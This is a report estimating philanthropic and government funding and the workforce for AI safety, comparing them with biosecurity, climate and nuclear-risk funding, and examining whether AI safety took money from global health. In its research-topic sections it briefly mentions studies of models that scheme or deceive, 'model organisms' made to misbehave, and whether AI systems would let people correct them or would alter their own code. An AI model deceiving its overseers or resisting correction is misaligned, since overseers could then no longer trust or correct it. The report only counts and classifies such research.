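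Other funders keep their reports private. Longview Philanthropy offers donors who give over $100,000 access to private funds for AI, digital minds and nuclear weapons policy. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview sends reports on these funds to the donors but does not publish them. This privacy may allow a fund to support sensitive work, but it prevents outsiders from checking the totals.

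Records also arrive late, and funders revise them. In mid-October, the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, had $0.3 million of grants on record for the year. Two weeks later it had $0.69 million, because the records now included seven more grants from the first quarter. A separate payout chart for the same fund shows $1.52 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund revised its 2026 total down by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after announcing it. A sudden drop in the latest year of any such series may therefore mean only that the records are incomplete.

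#### Disputed labels

Estimates of Coefficient Giving's AI spending in 2025 range from $324 million to $409 million. The lowest is the database total for its main AI fund. Manifund reached the highest by adding to this all $85 million from the fund for global catastrophic risks, some of which may have gone to work unrelated to AI. Coefficient Giving's own figure is $351 million, which would lower the field's total for 2025 from $566 million to about $508 million.

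Spending on AI safety and biosecurity is especially hard to separate. A grant to study whether chatbots help people make pathogens could count as either. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes such a case, a laboratory study that this association of AI companies is funding with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. Coefficient Giving counts its biosecurity programme separately from AI, but its spring 2026 call for proposals, *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, gave as one reason for the work that AI could make it easier for malicious people to develop biological weapons. The OpenAI Foundation instead includes biological defence in its AI programme, along with cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. If both funders used the same categories, the funding gap between AI and biosecurity would change,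 but nobody can work out by how much from public records.

Automated labelling also adds errors. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, relies mostly on AI to assign causes and uses guesses for funders that don't report their totals. Individual grants make up only 9% of the $47 million that *Trace* attributes to the Tactical Opportunities Fund, and the rest is an estimate.

Some AI safety spending takes the form of investments rather than grants. Coefficient Giving has started investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial stake in firms its policy work might affect. The malaria charity says these investments may reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The same money could then be counted twice, as AI safety spending and as a gift to global health. Charity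 grant totals don't include campaign spending, which is another way to influence policy. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported in October on AI safety spending in US elections.

Grants for AI ethics mostly fall outside these totals as well. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports €2.4 million of new funding in 2025 for work such as defending workers' rights and challenging AI-based profiling of migrants. This figure covers only one funder, so it doesn't show how much money goes to AI ethics overall.

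Critics and supporters have produced different totals for AI safety funding. Fortune (2025) reported that the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of warnings about AI, had traced more than $1 billion to a few donors connected with effective altruism. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited her research as evidence that public distrust of AI is manufactured. By November 2026, Trace had recorded $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders, going back to 2007. The two counts don't conflict, because Trace's covers more donors and a later date. Neither should be compared with another cause's yearly budget, because both cover many years.

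### Biosecurity

Coefficient Giving's $65 million is a minimum for biosecurity philanthropy in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added about $2.6 million, and Sentinel Bio and others also fund the field. The 5.4 to 1 ratio within Coefficient Giving is the safer comparison, because one organisation counted both sides in the same way. Dividing the $566 million for AI safety by the biosecurity grants of Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives more than 8 to 1, but this compares a whole field with only part of another.

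That ratio leaves out governments, whose ordinary public health spending also helps against engineered pathogens.

### Climate change

Climate philanthropy is much larger than AI safety philanthropy, though the gap is closing quickly. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to climate mitigation in 2024, or about 2.1% of all philanthropic giving worldwide. This figure covers work to limit climate change, mainly by cutting emissions, and excludes help for people adapting to a warmer climate.

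The range is wide because gifts from individuals are hard to trace. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) gives a narrower figure of $6 billion, up 30% in a year, which appears to cover only foundations. This figure is better for comparison with AI safety funding, because Manifund's list also consists mostly of foundations and funds and leaves out small individual donations.

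On that basis, foundations gave about 11 times as much to climate mitigation in 2024 as AI safety received in 2025. If climate giving stayed at $6 billion, the AI safety money expected for 2026 would reduce that ratio to about three to one. Climate giving has probably grown somewhat, since early signs suggest that it held steady or rose in 2025.

Single parts of the climate field are as large as AI safety was until this year. Clean electricity alone received $840 million from foundations in 2024, 50% more than all the AI safety philanthropy on Manifund's list for 2025. Most money for clean energy comes from outside philanthropy. Menon and Dooley put global investment in it at $2.2 trillion in 2025, and investors presumably made most of that investment for profit or for a reliable power supply. Clean energy is therefore far from neglected, but some climate work attracts few investors. Foundations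 gave less than $80 million to food and farming across Africa in 2024, even after more than doubling their funding in a year.

### Nuclear war

Philanthropy on nuclear weapons shrank while AI safety grew. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues in 2025?*, a question on a forecasting site, quotes yearly totals from a map of peace and security funding:

| Year | Nuclear philanthropy |
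|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

The total fell by two-thirds in three years. The 2021 figure may have been incomplete, since the question's author copied it soon after the year ended. Another count gives a different total for 2018, $51.9 million. Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group, which compile the underlying data, include foundations and public charities but not governments. In an earlier edition of their data, peace and security grants of every kind, from local peacebuilding to nuclear arms control, made up 1.2% of what the foundations gave.

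The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided roughly half of the money for nuclear security work, decided to leave the field. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* puts its last round of support at over $30 million between 2020 and 2023. Toma (2022) expected the departure to leave a gap of only about $5 million a year after accounting for new funders, but argued that filling it would not be enough because the field was already neglected.

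New funders have begun to put small sums into reducing nuclear risk. In April 2025 a group that included Longview Philanthropy and the Carnegie Corporation of New York committed $10.2 million, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Carl Robichaud, who directs Longview's nuclear programme, hoped people would look back on it as the moment the field revived. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the group's first open call drew nearly 500 applications and that 12 projects received a total of $5.44 million. The funded work includes models of how a nuclear war could escalate in orbit and a study of how inspectors might verify arms control in space.

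The group could have spent much more. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the awards covered about 8% of them by value. The low success rate is weaker evidence of a funding gap between the fields, because AI safety funders also reject many applicants. In 2026, a $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, funded 33 of 581 applications. The fields differ in how much money is available to large projects. Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution is almost twice what nuclear philanthropy received in its best year on record.

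Governments also spend money on preventing nuclear war, by securing nuclear material, inspecting sites and negotiating treaties. Philanthropy is probably only around 1% of the total, so losing half of the field's donations changes overall spending very little. The loss may still matter a good deal, because donors fund some work that officials can't easily pay for. Longview, for example, supports unofficial talks between experts from rival powers, which can continue when their governments have stopped talking.

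### Governments

Governments also pay for AI safety research. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, runs a fund of over £27 million called the Alignment Project. Its backers include charities and the companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, so not all of the money is public. In the United States, two government science funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, have a joint programme called AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year of work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

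Manifund mentions both programmes but leaves them out of its totals. Neither includes what the institutes spend on their own staff and computers. An institute that tests models before release may do more for safety through that work than through its grants, so counting only these programmes understates what governments contribute.

Government and company money can be hard to separate. In October 2026 NVIDIA promised $250 million worth of computing power over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. That is an average of $50 million a year, far more than most of the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025. But NVIDIA makes the chips and set the value itself, so its real cost is probably lower. Researchers also can't use computing power to pay salaries.

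### AI companies

The largest gap in these figures is what companies spend on their own safety teams. Companies include the teams' salaries and computing time in their research budgets, and it isn't obvious which work to count as safety. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. A narrow definition might include only research on keeping control of much more capable systems, while a broad one might also include ordinary testing for reliability.

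Companies' grants to outside researchers are easier to identify, but small. The Frontier Model Forum set up a fund of just over $10 million in 2023 and now appears to be winding it down. Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data, promised $5 million in September 2026.

Spending on AI as a whole is vastly larger. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, which uses company accounts, lists capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta of $376.1 billion in 2025 and $496.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Capital spending covers buildings and equipment, mainly data centres. For each dollar that the philanthropists on Manifund's list gave to AI safety in 2025, these four companies spent about $660. If the companies keep spending at the same pace to the end of 2026, the 2026 figure will be about $380, because philanthropy has grown faster than their capital spending.

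The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't measure how much AI companies neglect safety. The four companies' accounts don't separate AI from other uses of data centres, and they leave out what OpenAI and Anthropic spend themselves. Safety research also doesn't need to grow in proportion to the number of buildings. The comparison does show how much safety spending could be missing from the grant figures. If the four companies spent just 0.15% as much on safety as on buildings and equipment, they would match all the philanthropy on Manifund's list for 2025. AI safety would then be considerably less neglected than it appears from grants alone, at least for the kinds of work that companies have reason to do. They have less reason to pay for independent audits of themselves or for campaigns to regulate them.

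### The figures side by side

| Purpose | Amount | Year | Source | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $566 million | 2025 | Manifund | 13 funders, some overlap |
| AI safety | about $1.85 billion | 2026, expected | Manifund | same funders, partly plans |
| AI safety | $351 million | 2025 | Coefficient Giving | one funder's commitments |
| Biosecurity | $65 million | 2025 | Coefficient Giving | one funder's grants |
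| Climate mitigation | $6 billion | 2024 | Menon and Dooley | apparently foundations only |
| Climate mitigation | $11.7–18.4 billion | 2024 | ClimateWorks | foundations and individuals |
| Nuclear issues | $27.2 million | 2021 | *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues in 2025?* | foundations and charities |
| British AI alignment research | over £27 million | whole fund | Manifund | government, companies and charities |
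| Computing for British AI safety research | $250 million | five years from 2026 | Manifund | one company's own valuation |
| Data centres and other capital spending | $376.1 billion | 2025 | AIAIAI.FYI | four companies, not only AI |

Only the two Coefficient Giving rows are closely comparable, since they come from the same funder in the same year. The $566 million for AI safety and the $6 billion for climate mitigation are similar in scope but a year apart, and both are growing fast. The nuclear figure is also similar in scope but is four years older than the AI figure. The ratio of AI to nuclear funding is about 21 to 1 on these figures, but the true ratio for 2025 could easily be half or twice that. The last three rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank causes.

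### Does the money match the estimated risks?

In the earlier example of risks A and B, the best total budgets were proportional to the risks. The same rule gives a rough check on how money is split between AI and engineered pathogens.

| Basis | AI to engineered pathogens |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters' chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Ord's chance of existential catastrophe | 3 to 1 |
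| Specialists' chance of extinction by 2100 | 3 to 1 |
| Specialists' chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 4 to 1 |
| Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2025 | 5.4 to 1 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants in 2025 | 11 to 1 |
| Superforecasters' chance of extinction by 2100 | 38 to 1 |

Coefficient Giving's split gives AI a larger share than most of these estimates would support, but a much smaller one than the superforecasters' extinction figures would. The check therefore doesn't show a clear mistake in either direction. On this check, someone who wants to prevent catastrophes in general would favour biosecurity, while someone who cares only about extinction and trusts the superforecasters would favour AI. The check also assumes that the two problems are equally tractable, which nobody has established, and it should cover all spending worldwide, including public health for biosecurity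 and company safety teams for AI.

Both funders favour AI more heavily than ordinary effective altruists say they would. Respondents to the supplementary survey of 2023–24 split an imaginary budget about 1.5 to 1 between AI and all other existential risks. They answered before the latest forecasts of how soon powerful AI will arrive, and might choose differently now.

Nuclear war is the hardest case to judge in this way. Superforecasters rated it above AI as a cause of catastrophe, yet philanthropists give perhaps 20 times as much to AI safety. Philanthropy is around 1% of all spending on nuclear risk, so once government money is counted, nuclear risk may well get more than AI safety. For a donor worried mainly about catastrophes, the next dollar could therefore still do more for AI. That depends on how much of the government money reduces the risk of war and how much maintains programmes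 that would exist anyway.

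## How many researchers work on AI safety, and on what?

In 2025, about 1,100 people worked full time at organisations concerned with AI safety. The total is probably several thousand if it includes university researchers and more of the staff at AI companies. Much of the technical work is about understanding, training and attacking current AI models. AI safety accounts for 2% to 8% of AI research, depending mostly on the year and where the papers appeared. Few papers combine AI safety with AI ethics.

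### The 2025 headcount

The most detailed public headcount dates from September 2025. It covers 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones, such as policy institutes and campaign groups, and updates a similar count from 2022.

| Full-time equivalents | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

The person who made the count found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Each organisation's figure is an informed guess. Where only some of the staff work on AI safety, the figure also depends on a guess at what fraction do.

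People who knew the organisations soon found mistakes in the list. It showed 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but a researcher there counted about 18. It showed 25 non-technical staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought only about a quarter of them were relevant. Apart Research appeared twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

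These errors go in both directions and may roughly cancel out. The omissions make the total too low. A professor who studies how to make language models safe, or an engineer who spends two days a week on the subject, may not belong to any organisation with "AI safety" in its description. Several Chinese research groups are missing. The list also includes only 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined.

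The growth since 2022 is partly real and partly a result of finding more organisations. The estimate of how many people did technical safety research in 2016 rose from under 50 in the 2022 count to over 100 in the 2025 data. One reader argued that if later counts keep finding people whom earlier ones missed, the true number of technical researchers may be 50–100% higher than the current figure, or 900 to 1,200 people. But some of the revision comes from a crude assumption that every organisation has always had its present staff, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers at its founding in 2010. There is some independent evidence that non-technical work has grown, since the number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300.

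### Why other estimates run to several thousand

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026) says 1,100 is probably an undercount and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" work on misalignment, the danger that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend. Both figures are judgements by people who know the field rather than counts.

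Publication records suggest they are right that the headcount leaves out many people. Of 954 AI safety papers accepted at two leading machine learning conferences in 2026, only 150 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. The search missed some links, perhaps a tenth, but most of the papers still came from outside the dedicated field. The people who wrote them may have returned to other work after one safety paper, so they add less to the number of full-time equivalents than to the headcount.

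The number of AI safety researchers can vary several-fold depending on who counts as one. *Mind the Gap!*, a study of co-authorship in safety and ethics research, found 9,634 people whose papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 used the vocabulary of safety but not of ethics. Only 1,233 of them, about an eighth, had written at least two papers. The count also depends on which topics qualify and how much of their time people must spend on them.

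Three attempts to count the technical researchers working directly on existential risk from AI in 2022 produced very different results, according to an earlier post, *New 80,000 Hours estimate*.

| Starting point | Best estimate (FTEs) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| A database of people and organisations in the field | 196 | 76–536 |
| A list of organisations from 2022 | 267 | 110–552 |
| An earlier estimate that includes a share of academic research | 580 | 125–1,848 |

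The highest estimate is three times the lowest, probably largely because it allows for more academics. 80,000 Hours averaged the three estimates, added governance and strategy staff, and arrived at about 400 people, with a range of 200 to 1,000. It warned that the increase from its previous figure of 300 reflected a better estimate, not new researchers.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. According to Todd, 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates, but they have not come out. The field has probably grown quickly, given how much its funding has increased. Training programmes for would-be safety researchers expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the 2025 headcount of 1,100. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80% of its earlier participants went on to work in AI safety. If a similar share of this year's graduates did the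 same, the field would be far larger than it was in 2025. Many probably won't, because organisations mainly want senior researchers who can work without much supervision. Some people also attend more than one programme, so the graduate total overstates the number of new people.

### Comparison with other causes

A few thousand people is a small workforce for a global problem. According to 80,000 Hours, the Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization has over 8,000. Renewable energy provided about 16 million jobs worldwide in 2023.

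These comparisons show the rough scale, but they make AI safety look more neglected than it is. The figures for the charity and the health agency include all employees, including accountants and field staff, while the AI safety estimates are meant to include only people focused on the problem. Most renewable energy workers build or run equipment, work that is closer to ordinary industry than to research on preventing a catastrophe. A fair count would include only climate workers whose jobs exist to reduce emissions that market forces alone would not.

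Biosecurity and nuclear risk raise the same difficulty. The World Health Organization's staff numbers don't measure the biosecurity workforce, since most of its staff work on other health problems. It also wouldn't make sense to count everyone in a nuclear weapons programme as working to prevent nuclear war. A useful comparison would count only specialists, such as people who study how to detect engineered pathogens or verify arms control treaties. Without those counts, staff numbers can't show whether AI safety is more neglected than either field.

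### AI safety's share of AI research

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Yearly output roughly quadrupled over that period, but the share stayed at about 2% because AI research as a whole was growing too. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found the same share for 2017 to 2022.

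ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". Analysts used this definition to label a set of articles by hand. ETO then used keywords and other clues to label many more articles automatically, trained a classifier on them, and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database.

The definition includes research on controlling AI systems and aligning them with human intentions, as well as research on biased algorithms, explanations of automated decisions, and systems that fail when their input is noisy. It excludes most public policy research. ETO's 2% therefore includes a good deal of AI ethics and ordinary reliability engineering, but leaves out many of the people in the non-technical half of the headcount. The effect is visible in ETO's company data for 2019–2024, where Bosch, which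 makes car parts, published 93 safety articles, more than the chipmaker Nvidia, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made the top ten.

ETO's data now run to 2024, and its published figures allow a rough update of safety's share of AI research. The 11,829 safety articles with American authors are 21% of the safety total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts research on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles in all. Safety's share would then be just under 3%. This is only weak evidence that the share has risen, because the estimate involves a lot of rounding and the database changed between editions.

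A narrower measure shows a clear increase. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the most prestigious machine learning conferences, from 2019 to the middle of 2026. A language model classified each paper as about AI safety or not, based on its title and abstract, with separate categories for fairness and general reliability.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
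|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

The stricter definition gives a higher share than ETO's 2% mainly because the conference data include more recent years. From 2019 to 2023, safety papers made up only about 1% of those accepted at the three conferences, which is below ETO's figure, as expected with a stricter definition. Nearly all the growth came after 2023, and ETO's data include only one of those later years. Safety is no longer a negligible part of AI research, at least at the leading conferences.

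Some of the new papers would probably have appeared even if nobody worried about catastrophe. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and companies now routinely use it to make chatbots helpful. The preprint server that most AI researchers use received 25 papers on this technique in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The conference count includes 457 papers on training models to behave as intended. Excluding them all would reduce safety's share for the whole period from 4.2% to 3.4%, so most of the safety papers counted are on other topics.

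### The main topics

The 2025 headcount and the conference papers both sort safety research by topic. Only some of their categories match.

| Topic | Staff in 2025 (FTEs) | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: finding out what happens inside a model | 122 | 657 |
| Evaluations: testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 100 | 55 |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 11 | 45 |
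| AI control: limiting the harm a model could do if it worked against its users | 11 | 9 |
| Agent foundations: mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals | 8 | 27 |

Interpretability ranks first among the specific topics on both measures. The staff figure is imprecise because each organisation is assigned only one topic. For example, all 40 people listed at Anthropic count towards interpretability, though the company also does many other kinds of safety research. About 200 more people work at organisations with no single speciality, and about 80 work on the safety of language models in general.

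Many people work on evaluations but they publish few conference papers, so counting papers alone would make this part of the field look much smaller than it is. Half of the 100 people in that row work at the UK AI Security Institute, and most of the others work at METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that also test models. They probably write mainly reports on particular models, which a research conference would have little reason to accept.

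After interpretability, the largest groups of conference papers are on training models to behave as intended (457), defending them against deliberately misleading inputs (298), and attacking them to find weaknesses (286). Only 34 are about models that scheme or deceive, one of the dangers that most worry people who put AI first. Some research on interpretability or on supervising models may also help prevent deception, so this count may understate the work on the problem.

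Of the 489 people listed in non-technical work, about 220 work for organisations labelled as governance, 160 for research organisations and 80 for advocacy groups. The governance figure includes 50 people at the European Union's AI Office and 15 each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. Those two institutes work largely on present harms, so they fit better under AI ethics.

### What AI companies publish

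*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers the 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It identifies three neglected areas that the companies seemed unlikely to get much more incentive to study: multi-agent safety, AI systems designed to be safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave so they can study them. Five of the 2,328 conference papers were about model organisms, which suggests that such work was rare elsewhere too. The review is more than two years old, so the companies' priorities may have changed.

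Companies have more influence on the field than their number of papers suggests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that other researchers cite work on safety and reliability by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more often than similar work by leading universities. It also found signs that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. If companies are keeping more of their results private, paper counts will increasingly understate the work of their safety teams.

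### Is safety research mostly about existential risk?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that the field covers much more than existential risk. They think the close association between the two puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt existential risk resist safety measures in general.

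Their evidence is a systematic review. They searched two academic databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following references from 11 influential papers. After screening about 2,800 papers, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The most common type was noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify its inputs. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes questions such as whether an AI system would let people correct it or might alter its own code.

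The choice of search terms explains part of this result. "Robust" is the standard word for systems that cope with noise, so a search for it will find many papers on noise, whether or not their authors consider themselves safety researchers. The review also covers papers only up to November 2023 and mostly excludes preprints and online forums, where much of the work on existential risk appears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both limits. Their review makes a good case that peer-reviewed research has long dealt with practical safety problems, but it can't show what motivates the people in the 2025 headcount.

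Researchers can also study the same topic for different reasons. One who fears extinction and one who wants reliable medical software may both study why a model confidently gives wrong answers, and their papers might be hard to tell apart. Counting papers therefore can't show how many researchers rank AI above other dangers, and counting staff can show this only if they say why they took the job.

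### How often safety and ethics researchers write together

AI safety and AI ethics researchers have long disagreed over priorities, and few papers combine the two fields. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers by vocabulary. About 45% used only safety terms, 46% used only ethics terms, and 9.5% used both.

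The researchers then assigned each author to a field based on their papers and looked at who had written with whom. They found that 83% of collaborations were between two people in the same field, whereas random pairing would give about half, since the fields are similar in size. The links between the fields depend on a small number of people and papers. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the same-field share to 91%, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links.

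The 83% probably overstates the divide, because the study labels authors using the same papers that link them to each other. Two people who have only ever published together will always get the same label, even if one trained as a philosopher of justice and the other as a security engineer. Many authors also do some work in both fields. Among those with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both, although a safety paper might mention fairness only in passing. The 9.5% of papers with mixed vocabulary is a simpler measure of joint work and doesn't depend on how the study labels authors.

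AI safety and AI ethics research share some concerns. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that have already happened, and safety papers more with risks from future capabilities. Both groups covered opaque systems, results that other researchers can't reproduce, and weak governance. The comparison may exaggerate the differences, because the ethics papers all came from two specialist conferences, while most of the safety papers came from the websites of selected laboratories and researchers. A fairness paper from a general machine learning conference would appear in neither group.

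## Has AI safety taken resources from other causes?

AI safety has probably taken some money from global health, mainly between 2023 and 2025, when the largest funder gave much less to proven health charities. That funder has since reversed the cut and is spending more on both global health and farm animals in 2026. Some small organisations that study other catastrophes have shrunk, though it is harder to show that AI safety is the reason.

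### Three tests of crowding out

Another cause can lose out to AI safety in three senses:

- Its budget falls.
- Its share of all the money falls.
- It gets less than it would have received if nobody had made AI safety a priority.

Suppose donors give $100 million to health and $20 million to AI safety one year, then $120 million and $80 million the next. Health funding has grown by a fifth, but its share of the total has fallen from 83% to 60%. Whether AI safety has taken money from health depends on what the donors would otherwise have done with the extra $60 million they gave to AI safety. Health has lost $30 million if they would have given it half of that money, and nothing if they would have kept it all.

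Complete grant records are enough to answer the questions about budgets and shares, but they can't show what donors would have done if AI safety had not existed as a cause. The best evidence for that is the reasons funders give when they change a budget. This third test matters most, because a clinic that loses a grant is worse off whatever happens to its cause's share of funding.

Some loss in this third sense is almost unavoidable when the money comes from a single fortune. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation Good Ventures supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, plan to give away virtually all their wealth in their lifetimes, so each dollar they spend on AI safety eventually leaves one less for other causes. This doesn't apply to donors who give to AI safety but would not have given to anything else.

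### The cut to GiveWell

GiveWell researches health programmes in poor countries, such as malaria nets and vaccination, and directs donors' money to the most cost-effective ones. Coefficient Giving started as a GiveWell project and still gives through it, but the amounts it commits have varied widely.

| Year | Commitment to GiveWell | Coefficient Giving's total giving | GiveWell's share |
|---|---|---|---|
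| 2021 | $300 million | about $400 million | about 75% |
| 2022 | $350 million | over $650 million | about half |
| 2023 | $100 million | about $650 million | about 15% |
| 2024 | $100 million | about $650 million | about 15% |
| 2025 | $100 million | over $1 billion | under 10% |
| 2026 | $1 billion | about $2 billion, expected | about half |

The shares are approximate because GiveWell can spend a commitment after the year it was meant for. The 2026 total also looks too low, since Coefficient Giving's plans for GiveWell and AI safety alone come to more than $2 billion.

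The commitment first fell short of expectations in 2022, by $150 million. Good Ventures had tentatively planned to give GiveWell's recommendations $500 million that year and again in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* attributes the shortfall to a stock market decline, so it is not evidence that AI safety took money from other causes.

Berger and Oehlsen (2023), in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, gave several reasons for the 2023 cut. Coefficient Giving's available assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021, and it had found more good opportunities to reduce global catastrophic risks. Both changes led it to reconsider how to divide its money, and global health and wellbeing ended up with less than its staff had expected. Within that smaller budget, newer programmes such as clean air in South Asia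 looked like better value than GiveWell's last few grants.

This is the clearest evidence that AI safety cost global health money, because the funder itself connected the two. But AI grants could explain at most two-thirds of the cut, even if all of that money would otherwise have gone to GiveWell. The yearly commitment fell by $250 million, and Coefficient Giving later reported $168 million in AI grants for 2024. The share is probably much smaller, because Coefficient Giving had been funding AI safety for years before the cut, and catastrophic risks also include pandemics.

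GiveWell's funding was also easy to cut because Berger and Oehlsen expected other donors to cover its best programmes. In April 2023, GiveWell's median projection was that these donors would give $421 million in 2024, but they gave $307 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). The same post revised the method for comparing GiveWell's grants with Coefficient Giving's own, which made GiveWell's look 44% more favourable. Some of the original cut may therefore have rested on an unfavourable estimate of GiveWell's work.

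The GiveWell figures also overstate the loss to global health as a whole. In 2023, Coefficient Giving planned to keep its spending on global health and wellbeing at about the 2021 level. In 2025, about 35% of the roughly $1 billion it gave went to global health, more than three times what it had committed to GiveWell for that year.

### The squeeze that was partly missing data

*Historical EA funding data: 2025 update* (Rubens, 2025), a widely read analysis from November 2025, found that total grants across the effective altruism movement had fallen steadily since 2022. It also seemed to show that global health lost funding in 2025 to AI safety and other long-term work. Rubens combined grant databases from GiveWell, Coefficient Giving and two smaller funders with totals from Animal Charity Evaluators, then removed duplicates and adjusted for inflation. The records for 2025 were incomplete,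 so Rubens estimated the full year from the part that looked finished, which for GiveWell meant doubling the first six months.

Readers soon found gaps in the estimate. GiveWell expected to grant $350 million in 2025, about $155 million more than estimated, and Coefficient Giving's database might have been missing up to half of its spending on catastrophic risks. Rubens added the missing money and two more funders, and withdrew some of the original conclusions. Total giving no longer appeared to be falling, and GiveWell's was steady but not growing as fast as the total.

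Even the corrected figure for GiveWell was too low. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) puts its 2025 grants at $418 million, more than twice the first estimate. GiveWell's budget appeared to fall only because records came in late, but the corrected figures still show a fall in its share.

One reader used the same data to compare 2022 with 2024, when the records were more complete. Funding had fallen by 9% for global health, 13% for work on long-term risks and 23% for animal welfare. If AI safety had been taking large sums from the other causes in those two years, funding for long-term risks should have risen. The comparison is only suggestive, because published databases leave out some grants.

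### Who changed the shares

Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that effective giving organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. The share for reducing global catastrophic risks, which includes AI safety, rose from about 20% to about 30%. Global health received about half of the 2025 money.

On these figures, global health's budget must have grown from 2024 to 2025, even if its share of the total fell. In 2024, all causes other than catastrophic risks combined received about 80% of $1.2 billion, or $960 million. In 2025, global health alone received about $1 billion.

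The shift towards catastrophic risks came from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Among other donors, global health's share rose from about 60% to 70%, and the share for catastrophic risks fell from about 20% to 10%. Part of this was due to GiveWell, since all its money goes to global health and these donors more than doubled what they gave through it. Even without GiveWell, the share for catastrophic risks fell from 30% to 20%. Cuts to government aid may have prompted some donors to give more for health, though Moore was unsure how much difference the cuts made.

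These percentages are rough, and Moore used the AI model Claude to help estimate them. They leave out Macroscopic and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which both support AI safety, so they probably understate its share. Still, they don't suggest that ordinary donors are abandoning malaria charities for AI safety.

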